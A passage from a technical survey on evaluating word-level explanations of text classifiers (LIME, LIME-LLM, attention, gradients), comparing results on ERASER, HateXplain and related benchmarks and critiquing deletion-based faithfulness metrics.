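
where z_α is the value from the normal distribution for the required level of confidence and z_p is the value that the test actually reached. For example, suppose that the test reached a significance level of 0.20 with 5,000 texts and the user wants 0.05. The two values are 0.84 and 1.645, so n′ is about 19,100. The number rises steeply as the gap between two words shrinks, with half the gap requiring four times as many texts. If two words have exactly the same effect, no number is enough, so Zhou and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit.

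A stable list can still be wrong. With unlimited altered texts, LIME would give "good" a coefficient of 0.13 every time in the earlier example, but removing the word would still lower the classifier's output by 0.4.

### Altered texts that nobody would write

Many of LIME's altered texts are ungrammatical, such as the running example without "dull". The classifier was trained on real reviews, so its output for an ungrammatical text may reflect the broken grammar as well as the missing word. The problem is most obvious in classifiers that label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. If a sentence is already ungrammatical, deleting almost any word leaves it ungrammatical, so the output may barely change whichever word is deleted.

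*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps that LIME leaves when it removes words. It makes 20 versions of each text. In each version, some words stay unchanged and a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces the others. In half the versions, the language model has to preserve the predicted class, so it might replace "dull" with "slow". In the other half, it has to push the text towards another class, perhaps with "gripping". The method then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does.

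Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, 50 each from SST-2, HateXplain and CoLA. They compared the word rankings with human highlights using ROC-AUC, the probability that a method ranks a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one, so random rankings score 0.5. In the table, integrated gradients requires access to the network's internals, and LLiMe is an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the whole text freely.

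| Method | SST-2 | *HateXplain* | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three datasets, but the scores measure agreement with people, so they do not show that its surrogate matches the classifier better than LIME's does. The comparison with LIME also looks unreliable. LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA is so far below chance that it must have ranked the highlighted words towards the bottom. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

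One possible cause is that the package explains the class with index 1 by default. In the usual releases of the data, that class is "acceptable" for CoLA and "normal" for *HateXplain*, and none of the test texts from those datasets belonged to it. Half the SST-2 texts were positive and half negative, so the default would reverse half the rankings and pull the score towards 0.5, which matches the observed score. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits all three scores.

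Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the package's default for text is 25. At 0.75, a version of the running sentence with one word missing would have a weight below 10⁻¹⁵. The reported gains of 34% to 135% over LIME are therefore weak evidence that fluent rewrites are better than deletions.

Fluent rewrites also give the user less control over what changes. When LIME deletes "dull", the user knows what the altered text contains. When a language model replaces it with "gripping", the fall in the negative probability is partly due to "gripping", so the coefficient for "dull" depends on the language model's replacements. LIME-LLM is also more likely to replace words that already seem important, and it gives the language model a target class. The explanation can therefore reflect what the language model associates with negative reviews, which might improve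 agreement with people without improving faithfulness.

Another concern is that LIME-LLM fits its surrogate to the classifier's outputs on only 20 versions of a post, while an average *HateXplain* post has 23 tokens. Results also depend on the language model. On *HateXplain*, the score was 0.550 with GPT-4.1 and 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash. Language models may also refuse to rewrite offensive posts. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the *HateXplain* texts, and Mihaila and colleagues suspect that safety filters caused this.

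### A good average can hide a bad fit

Local fidelity is usually averaged over many altered inputs, most of which may be some distance from the input the user wants to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how much this matters. He trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided between two classes. He fitted a simple surrogate to 3,000 altered inputs around each point and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

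The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.0536 over all the test inputs, but 0.1094 over those closest to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, so they had little influence on the overall average. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

All of Burger's data are artificial or tabular, and this experiment used logistic surrogates rather than LIME's own procedure. He also chose points near the boundary between classes, where a curved boundary is hard to imitate. LIME for text reduces this problem by giving more weight to texts closer to the original, but does not remove it. The original is one of 5,000 texts, so the surrogate's error on it has almost no effect on R². In the eight-word example, the surrogate predicts 0.79 for the full sentence, while the invented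 classifier outputs 0.9.

Burger's last experiment did use LIME's fitting procedure, on census records and a random forest. Fitting the surrogate to a second random sample from the same neighbourhood changed the top feature for 8% of the 250 records. Shuffling the values of each feature among the altered records changed it for 20%. Yet all the surrogates predicted the forest's outputs about equally well, with average squared errors between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Good fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that only the listed features could explain the outputs.

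LIME's own method of altering records had a higher error, 0.0172. A program that detects unusual inputs flagged 36% of the records LIME altered, compared with 10% of real ones. These results suggest that more realistic alterations can improve the surrogate's fit near real inputs, although the sampling methods also differed in other ways.

### Other repairs

Researchers have proposed many variants of LIME, usually to fix one weakness at a time. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list 14, including their own. Some of them are relevant to the problems above:

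| Variant | Change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| DLIME | Replaces random sampling with fixed groups of similar records | May miss subtle patterns |
| BayLIME | Combines the altered inputs with prior knowledge | Wrong prior knowledge biases the result |
| OptiLIME | Searches for a bandwidth that balances fit and stability | Takes a lot of computing |
| Anchors | Gives a rule instead of coefficients | Struggles with complex outputs |
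| LIMEtree | Uses decision trees as the surrogate | Harder to read than a linear model |

Rules and trees can directly express the combination of "not" and "good", which a list of separate coefficients cannot. Shrestha and colleagues instead use a surrogate made of connected straight pieces, which can also include combinations of features. This surrogate and a different sampling method together reduced the error by an average of 65% compared with LIME on five tabular datasets. But much of this work concerns tables. DLIME, for example, needs a set of similar records, and there is no obvious equivalent for a single review.

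### Checking an explanation before using it

Users of the standard package can detect most of these failures. They can first test the surrogate on altered texts that were not used to fit it. The package calculates R² on the same texts it used to fit the surrogate, so the value can be too high, especially if there are few texts. *SPEX* (2025), which introduced a method for explaining large language models, calculates R² on 10,000 random altered versions of each text.

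Burger's experiment illustrates why a single R² is not enough. It is better to report the error separately for the original text and for texts with one, two, three or more missing words. The running sentence has only 255 altered versions, so the user can compare the surrogate with the classifier on all of them. If readers will see five words, the surrogate to test is the one with those five words. Burger points out that there is no general threshold for an acceptable error, because that depends on the explanation's purpose.

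The next step is to repeat the run with about ten different seeds and count how often each word makes the list. Overall similarity scores are unsuitable for this purpose because they can stay high when the list changes. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure stability by the cosine similarity between the coefficients from different runs, which is 1 when they are proportional. If "plot" and "and" exchanged their coefficients of 0.04 and 0.01 in the running sentence, the similarity would still be 0.994, but one of the five words with the largest coefficients would have changed.

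Ten runs of 5,000 texts require 50,000 queries, unless the text is short enough for the user to store and reuse the outputs. Trying several bandwidths requires no extra queries, since the user can reweight the same outputs. Values of 10, 25 and 50 in the package's units are a reasonable start. If a word's coefficient changes sign between them, its effect probably depends on other words, and the user can find which ones with the four-output test described above.

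A word that drops out in some runs or changes sign should not be on the list, even if that leaves fewer than five words. An explanation that passes all the checks can still be wrong if the classifier's owner has something to hide, because a developer can build a model to mislead LIME.

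## Scoring the extracted words against human highlights and by deletion

To compare extraction methods over a whole dataset, researchers measure how much the extracted words overlap with words that people highlighted, which shows plausibility. They also delete words and run the classifier again, which should show faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues defined most of the standard scores in *ERASER* and presented them as a starting point for further research. Later studies often keep the names of the scores but change how they are calculated.

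### Overlap with human highlights

Suppose that people marked "dull", "not" and "good" in the running sentence. BERT's five words with the highest attention weights were "dull", "good", "acting", "plot" and "not". Precision is the share of extracted words that people marked, here 3/5 = 0.6. Recall is the share of marked words that the method extracted, here 3/3 = 1. Token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75

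Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one list. Here it is also 3/5 = 0.6, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If the method had extracted seven words, including the same three correct ones, IOU would drop to 3/7 = 0.43, below the threshold, while token F1 would fall only to 0.6.

LIME's list depends on how negative coefficients are treated. Ranking words by the absolute value of their coefficients gives the same top five words as attention, and so the same scores. Ranking them by support for the negative class gives "dull", "not", "acting", "plot" and "and", with a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.67, a token F1 of 0.5 and an overlap of 2/6 = 0.33.

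*ERASER* applies the overlap to spans (unbroken stretches of text) rather than to whole lists. An extracted span matches a human span if their overlap is more than 0.5, and IOU F1 is the F1 score for these matches. The result depends on how the software groups the extracted words. If it joins neighbouring words, the attention list has four spans, "plot", "dull", "acting" and "not good". Two of them match the human spans "dull" and "not good", so IOU F1 is 0.67. If it treats each word as its own span, "not" and "good" each cover exactly half of "not good", so neither matches. Only "dull" does, and IOU F1 drops to 0.29. Such a difference may explain why BERT's attention gets a token F1 of 0.497 on *HateXplain* but an IOU F1 of only 0.130.

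These scores ignore the order of the words within the list. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the whole ranking, so nobody has to choose k. The curve shows precision and recall as a cut-off moves down the ranking. In the attention ranking, precision is 1 at "dull", still 1 at "good", and 0.6 at "not" in fifth place. One common way to calculate the area is to average these three values, which gives 0.87. LIME's ranking by size puts the three marked words at the top, so it scores 1.

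A random ranking of the words gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words that people highlighted, which is about 0.3 in this sentence and far less in a long article. An AUPRC of 0.28 could therefore be excellent on one dataset and no better than chance on another.

### Whose highlights?

Scoring against human highlights assumes that the highlights are correct, but people disagree about which words to highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average overlap of 0.35 between annotators on *HateXplain*, so a typical annotator would fall below the 0.5 threshold when scored against another. The average was 0.67 on a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians, annotated by two experts.

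Researchers usually merge the annotators' highlights into one reference, and the merging rule affects the scores. Suppose one person marks only "dull", a second marks "dull", "not" and "good", and a third marks "not", "good" and "acting". A majority vote gives the three words used above. The union of all highlights adds "acting", which raises the attention list's token F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. A third option keeps the share of annotators who marked each word, so "dull" counts for 0.67 and "acting" for 0.33.

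Agreement also varies with the task. In *ERASER*, individual annotators matched the majority with an F1 of 0.80 on film reviews and 0.62 on BoolQ. These figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own highlights counted toward the majority.

The human highlights also depend on the annotation rules. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark words in both sentences of a contradictory pair, but could mark words only in the second sentence if the two were unrelated. A classifier that relied on the first sentence of an unrelated pair would lose points for a faithful rationale.

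### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need no human highlights. For the class that the classifier predicted,

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

The classifier gave the example sentence a 0.95 probability of being negative. Suppose it gives 0.58 to "the was and the was", the sentence without the five attention words, and 0.91 to "plot dull acting not good", those five words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.58 = 0.37, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04. High comprehensiveness is good because it shows that removing the words changed the output a lot, and low sufficiency is good because it shows that the words alone nearly reproduce the output.

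Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident in its decision when the words that supposedly explained it were removed. Negative sufficiency means that it was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, perhaps because the other words supported another class.

A single pair of scores depends on k, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over five deletion sizes, from 1% to 50% of the tokens. In a ten-word sentence, the 10%, 20% and 50% cut-offs delete the first one, two and five words of the attention ranking. If these deletions lower the probability by 0.28, 0.33 and 0.37, the average is 0.33. The 1% and 5% cut-offs cover less than one word, so the full procedure suits long texts better.

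Other researchers average differently. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) removes all the tokens one by one, starting with the highest-ranked for comprehensiveness and the lowest-ranked for sufficiency. "Soft" versions of the two scores, which Muscato and colleagues also report, alter every token to a degree that depends on its weight instead of deleting a fixed list. Two papers' "comprehensiveness" scores on the same dataset may therefore not be comparable.

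The choice between ordinary deletion and the soft version can reverse a result. Muscato and colleagues compared two ways of training BERT on the *HateXplain* highlights. With ordinary deletion, the second looked better because its sufficiency score was lower (−0.013, against 0.067 for the first). With the soft version, the first looked better, scoring 0.145 against 0.283.

Muscato and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency across their models. They describe it as a trade-off, but lower sufficiency is better, so the two scores tend to improve together.

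### The first large comparison

The *ERASER* paper compares attention, gradients, LIME and random rankings on all seven datasets. For five of them, the classifier was BERT followed by a recurrent network with an attention layer. The texts in the other two were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues replaced it with fixed word vectors. Each cell in the table gives the scores for attention, LIME and random rankings, in that order. The deletion scores are averages over the five deletion sizes.

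| Dataset | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 / 0.280 / 0.259 | 0.129 / 0.187 / 0.058 | 0.097 / 0.093 / 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 / 0.513 / 0.357 | 0.105 / 0.437 / 0.081 | 0.583 / 0.389 / 0.487 |
| FEVER, checking factual claims | 0.235 / 0.291 / 0.244 | 0.037 / 0.212 / 0.034 | 0.122 / 0.014 / 0.122 |
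| MultiRC | 0.244 / 0.208 / 0.186 | 0.036 / 0.213 / 0.029 | 0.052 / −0.079 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 / 0.544 / 0.594 | 0.080 / 0.223 / 0.072 | 0.217 / 0.143 / 0.224 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 / 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.010 / 0.028 / 0.000 | 0.022 / −0.154 / 0.005 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 / 0.014 / 0.014 | −0.002 / 0.006 / −0.001 | −0.023 / −0.128 / −0.026 |

On film reviews, attention matched human highlights much better than LIME, but deleting LIME's words had a larger effect on the classifier's prediction. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention may provide plausible but unfaithful explanations. LIME had better deletion scores on all seven datasets, although the test favors it because LIME also chooses its words by deleting them.

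Attention looks even weaker when compared with random rankings. On FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, deleting the words with the most attention had barely more effect than deleting random ones. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words. LIME also beats attention by a wide margin on every e-SNLI score, including agreement with people, so the pattern from film reviews does not hold for every dataset.

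On BoolQ and Evidence Inference, deleting the words each method selected had little effect on the classifier's output. The classifiers were poor, with F1 scores of 0.471 and 0.429, and a list of words can't explain much about the decisions of a classifier that has learned little from the text. DeYoung and colleagues note that poor classifiers tend to produce poor rankings.

Attention's AUPRC of about 0.5 on these two datasets may be an artefact, even though random rankings score only 0.014 and 0.074. If every token has the same weight, some software draws the precision-recall curve as a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to the share of highlighted tokens at full recall. With about 1% of tokens highlighted, the area under that line is 0.505. Nearly uniform weights would also explain why attention's deletion scores are so close to random on Evidence Inference. This explanation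 is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to count the two AUPRC scores in attention's favour.

### Attention and LIME on hateful posts

Mathew and colleagues applied the same scores to *HateXplain*. Its posts came from Twitter and Gab and contained words from lists of hateful and abusive terms. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority considered a post hateful or offensive, two or three of them highlighted the parts that were reasons for their label. Mathew and colleagues dropped 919 posts on which all three labels differed.

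The human highlights often contain the same few words. The three most common content words in the highlights for offensive posts appear in 47% of those posts, and the top three for hateful posts appear in 30%. A method that only marked well-known insults would therefore match the human highlights fairly well, whatever the classifier did.

Mathew and colleagues scored the top five tokens from each method for the four classifiers with attention. The table gives the attention score first and the LIME score second. "Trained on highlights" means training also pushed the attention weights towards the human highlights.

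| Classifier | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.369 / 0.386 | 0.278 / 0.308 | 0.001 / −0.075 |
| Recurrent, trained on highlights | 0.506 / 0.407 | 0.281 / 0.343 | 0.039 / −0.075 |
| BERT | 0.497 / 0.468 | 0.447 / 0.436 | 0.057 / 0.008 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 0.411 / 0.452 | 0.424 / 0.500 | 0.160 / 0.004 |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that LIME seems to produce more faithful results than attention. LIME has better sufficiency for all four classifiers and better comprehensiveness for three. The exception is plain BERT, where attention has slightly higher comprehensiveness (0.447 against 0.436), while LIME has better sufficiency (0.008 against 0.057). The study therefore gives only weak evidence for preferring LIME with an ordinary fine-tuned BERT model. The results also lack a random baseline, which matters because five tokens are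 about a fifth of an average post, and deleting any five might change the output.

A score for attention or LIME always depends on the classifier as well as the explanation method. Training on human highlights raised attention's token F1 in the recurrent network but lowered it in BERT. In BERT, it also made attention's deletion scores worse and LIME's better. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) changed the recurrent model's attention layer, and LIME's agreement with human highlights rose on all three measures. Attention's agreement rose on IOU F1 but fell on token F1 and AUPRC.

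### A study that reverses the order

The 2026 results of Qureshi and colleagues appear to contradict the earlier ones. They tested LIME, attention and two gradient methods on HateXplain and on BullySent, which has about 6,400 posts. Gradient × input multiplies each token's vector by its gradient, and integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. "Drop" is the fall in confidence after deleting the top k words, which is the same measure as comprehensiveness.

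| Method | *HateXplain*: token F1 | *HateXplain*: drop | BullySent: token F1 | BullySent: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

On HateXplain, LIME had by far the smallest deletion effect, 0.25 against 0.64 for attention. Its rankings correlated at near or below zero with those of the other methods, while those of attention and gradient × input correlated at about 0.45. Qureshi and colleagues take these results as support for existing doubts about LIME's faithfulness. But on BullySent, LIME had a larger deletion effect than attention and matched the human highlights best. The paper's appendix describes LIME's deletion effect as low on both datasets and attention's match with the human highlights as the best on both, but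 the paper's table contradicts this.

LIME probably did poorly on *HateXplain* partly because Qureshi and colleagues gave it only 128 altered texts per post, rather than the usual 5,000, to save time. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so the coefficients would be about six times as noisy. An average post would have only five or six altered texts per coefficient. BullySent posts are shorter, according to Qureshi and colleagues, so each coefficient would have more altered texts, and LIME did do better there. LIME's token F1 on *HateXplain* was also less than half of the 0.468 that Mathew and colleagues obtained with BERT. The two studies used different classifiers and merged the annotators' highlights differently, but a gap that large suggests a problem with the set-up.

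Qureshi and colleagues attribute LIME's low agreement with the other methods to the fact that it scores whole words while the others score word pieces. They give the example of insults inside longer words, where only the other methods can mark the insult by itself. This difference could affect the correlations, but it does not easily explain why deleting LIME's words caused only a small drop. They merged the pieces into words before comparing the rationales with human highlights. If they also merged them before deletion, all four methods removed whole words. Otherwise, LIME removed more text per item than the others, which should have made its drop larger.

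The number of deleted words, k, may also have differed between methods. Qureshi and colleagues tried values of k up to 25 for the other methods but only up to about 10 for LIME, and their table does not show which k was used for each figure. Deleting 25 words removes an entire *HateXplain* post of average length.

The most serious problem is that each row of the table describes a different classifier. Qureshi and colleagues trained four models, each to bring a different method's scores closer to the human highlights, then scored each method on its own model. Attention weights are part of the network, so training can directly shift them toward the highlighted words, whereas LIME's coefficients change only if the model's outputs for altered texts change. The table therefore cannot show which method explains a given classifier best.

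Edin and colleagues show why deletion scores from different models are hard to compare, using two models with four inputs each. The first adds up its inputs with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1 when all inputs are present, and the weights are a perfect explanation of each model. As the inputs are deleted one by one, from most to least important, the first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer inputs.

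Real classifiers differ even more. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could achieve was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest possible values for that model and text. Rescaling often changed which model looked most faithful but rarely changed the order of methods within one model. The problem is therefore less likely to affect the comparisons of attention and LIME in *ERASER* and *HateXplain*, which used the same classifier for both methods.

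A change in training can shift deletion scores for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation method. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, added a penalty against social stereotypes when training a classifier on human-rights judgments. Sufficiency with the top 5% of tokens worsened from 0.128 to 0.170, and it worsened in all five training runs, while the classifier's F1 hardly changed. Randomly pairing the words in the penalty, which removed its intended meaning, had nearly the same effect.

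### When two methods disagree

Many users run several explanation methods and hope the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They typically looked at the top five to ten features and cared about which features appeared, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw values from different methods could not be compared.

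Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into scores that compare two top-k lists. Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear on both lists. Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those with the same position and sign.

For the running sentence, attention ranks the top words as "dull, good, acting, plot, not", and LIME ranks them by coefficient size as "dull, not, good, acting, plot". Feature agreement is 5/5 = 1, but rank agreement is only 1/5 = 0.2, because only "dull" is in the same position in both lists. If a reader takes every attention word as support for the negative class, sign agreement is 0.8, since LIME gives "good" a negative coefficient. If LIME's words are instead ranked by their support for the negative class, the list is "dull, not,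 acting, plot, and", and feature agreement with attention falls to 0.8 while rank agreement rises to 0.6.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a form of SHAP and four gradient methods on a recurrent classifier of AG News articles, with k = 11. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME's rank correlations with the gradient methods were 0.4 to 0.6, higher than SHAP's 0.2 to 0.4.

Unlike Krishna and colleagues, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) included attention in *Order in the Court*. They explained the decisions of a recurrent network and DistilBERT on 500 texts from each of five datasets, combining DistilBERT's attention layers by rollout. The table shows the average Kendall's τ.

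| Dataset | Recurrent: attention and LIME | Recurrent: LIME and integrated gradients | DistilBERT: attention and LIME | DistilBERT: LIME and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.133 | 0.497 | 0.136 | 0.286 |
| IMDb | 0.201 | 0.654 | 0.126 | 0.105 |
| SNLI | 0.220 | 0.267 | 0.143 | 0.153 |
| MultiNLI, similar to SNLI | 0.196 | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.179 |
| Quora, whether two questions match | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.162 | 0.141 |

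Attention and LIME had little agreement on any dataset or model. LIME and integrated gradients agreed fairly well for the recurrent network on film reviews but much less for DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 altered texts for LIME with both models, so the number of samples alone is unlikely to explain the lower agreement.

Neely and colleagues argue that agreement between methods does not measure their quality. Each ranking shows only part of a model's behaviour, so methods that disagree may be equally faithful. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, there is no reason to rank one word above the other. Even people may not know how to rank words that are not strongly positive or negative. This also weakens the argument from Jain and Wallace's low correlations, although their experiments with altered attention weights do not depend on agreement between methods.

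High agreement between methods doesn't guarantee that they are right either. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.8 between LIME's and SHAP's word scores, but both methods delete or mask words and observe the output, so they can make the same errors. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which examines models that summarise news articles, attention agreed most with DeepLIFT, a method that traces contributions back through the network, and LIME agreed least with the others. A vote among methods would therefore favour whichever type of method was most common.

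*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats disagreement between methods as a reason to investigate. Disagreement can count against a method only if both methods are meant to measure the same quantity. The first step is to check that they explain the same output and use the same units, such as whole words, and the second is to compare how they treat missing words. Attention and LIME fail the first check because an attention weight does not measure a change in any class's probability. A test in *Contrast-CAT* confirmed that attention also ranks the words almost identically for every class, so a user who uses LIME to explain the wrong class may see a disagreement that has nothing to do with the classifier.

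Few practitioners have such a procedure. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses people either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do. When the list of words is short, the user can often test them on the classifier directly. In the running sentence, the two methods disagree most clearly about "good", which attention ranks second and LIME counts against the negative class. The four-output test described earlier would show whether the word's effect depends on "not".

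## Checking whether a deletion score measures faithfulness

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how the classifier responds to texts with words missing. In the running example, deleting the five words with the highest attention weights lowered the probability of the negative class by 0.37. Comprehensiveness counts the whole drop as lost evidence, but part of it may have occurred because the remaining text, "the was and the was", was unlike any training review. Both scores may also favor LIME over attention, because LIME finds its words by deleting words and attention does not.

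### Why strange texts are a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that the change in words must have caused any fall in probability, since nothing else changed. The important question is why the classifier gave that particular output. Its output for an ordinary review mostly reflects what it learned from its training data. Its output for a fragment unlike anything in that data depends much more on chance factors, such as the random numbers that training started from.

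Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. A word's importance is measured by replacing it with the mask token, so every altered text is the same lone mask. The dictionary contains no masks, so the classifier's output for one is close to arbitrary. If "excellent" gets a 0.95 probability of being positive and a lone mask happens to get 0.90, the importance of "excellent" is the difference, 0.05. If another training run gives the mask 0.30, the importance is 0.65. The score largely reflects chance rather than what readers expect it to measure, which is what the classifier learned about "excellent".

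The size of the problem depends on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed tokens. Cutting tokens out of the text, as the LIME package does by default, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over replacements suggested by a language model often lowered it by over 10 points more than the best option did. That result is harder to interpret because, as with LIME-LLM's rewrites, a natural replacement can add new evidence.

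### Does the test favour LIME?

A test can favour a method that resembles it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an extreme case, a test of whether the word scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and for a blank input. Methods whose scores are designed to add up this way pass automatically. LIME would have a less direct advantage on deletion scores, because it fits a model to thousands of random deletions and the test then makes a few specific ones.

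The *ERASER* results only partly fit this suspicion. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. But gradients, which involve no deletions, also beat attention on all seven, so a bias towards deletion methods cannot be the only reason for attention's low comprehensiveness. The size of LIME's lead is more doubtful. On FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues report 0.059 for gradients, less than a third of LIME's score. Gradients had better sufficiency than attention on only two datasets, so they don't similarly support LIME's better sufficiency.

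Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, found direct evidence of this kind of bias. They compared three methods on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg replaces it with words that BERT predicts for the gap, and HEDGE replaces the other words with padding, a filler token. The table shows each method's scores when the test applied each of these edits to 20% of the words. Higher scores are better.

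| Edit used in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace important words with BERT's predictions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method ranked first when the test edited the text the same way the method does, although Marg's lead was small. Ju and colleagues argue that a deletion score is an explanation method too, since the score for a single word is exactly leave-one-out. The score would then measure agreement between two methods rather than faithfulness. They did not test LIME, but the same concern applies because LIME also deletes words by default.

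In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) searched directly for the word ranking with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a RoBERTa classifier. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.327 for simple gradients and 0.218 for random rankings. A faster version of the search scored 0.717 in less than a tenth of LIME's running time. Anyone who defines a good explanation by its comprehensiveness therefore has little reason to use LIME.

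Zhou and Shah then looked for signs that these tailored rankings failed in other ways, and found few. When they removed words in ranked order until the predicted class changed, they had to remove 25.2% of the words with the search's rankings and 28.1% with LIME's. The search's results also didn't collapse when they added random noise to the rankings. A ranking fitted to deletions can therefore still be informative. LIME's own rankings are far from optimal on the test. Hase and colleagues tried random word lists and kept the best, with the same limit on classifier runs as LIME, and this search achieved better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons.

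To test for the bias directly, one could run LIME twice on the same classifier, once deleting words and once replacing them, and then score both LIME lists and the attention list with both kinds of edit. If LIME's lead over attention shrank whenever the scoring used a different kind of edit from the one LIME had used, part of the lead would be due to the bias. Neither *ERASER* nor Ju and colleagues made this comparison.

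### Raising the score without changing the rationale

A deletion score can also change when the rationale does not. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, modified BERT classifiers so that they treated fragments differently from whole texts. On ordinary film reviews, the predictions and rationales stayed the same, and so did the F1 score of 92.4 out of 100. Comprehensiveness rose sharply for every method:

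| Rationale | Original classifier | Modified classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

This is possible because fragments are easy to tell from whole texts. In 85% to 94% of cases, a program could distinguish whole film reviews, rationales and the remains of reviews, and identify which class a fragment had come from. A classifier may process a whole review and its remains differently.

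Random words used as explanations for a modified classifier scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original. A higher score on one classifier therefore doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful than another's. This matters to buyers because a vendor could raise a classifier's score without improving its explanations. Attention also scored higher than LIME after modification, but Hsia and colleagues modified the classifier separately for each method, so those scores also come from different classifiers.

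Comparing attention and LIME on one unmodified classifier is safer, because both scores then depend on the same classifier's responses to fragments. The comparison can still mislead, because the two methods may leave fragments that differ in how strange they are. Hsia and colleagues conclude that deletion scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. Their experiment shows how far the scores can depart from faithfulness, but not how far they do for ordinary classifiers. It is compatible with Zhou and Shah's more favourable results, because Zhou and Shah improved the rankings for a fixed classifier, whereas Hsia and colleagues changed the classifier and kept the rationales.

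### Retraining on reduced texts

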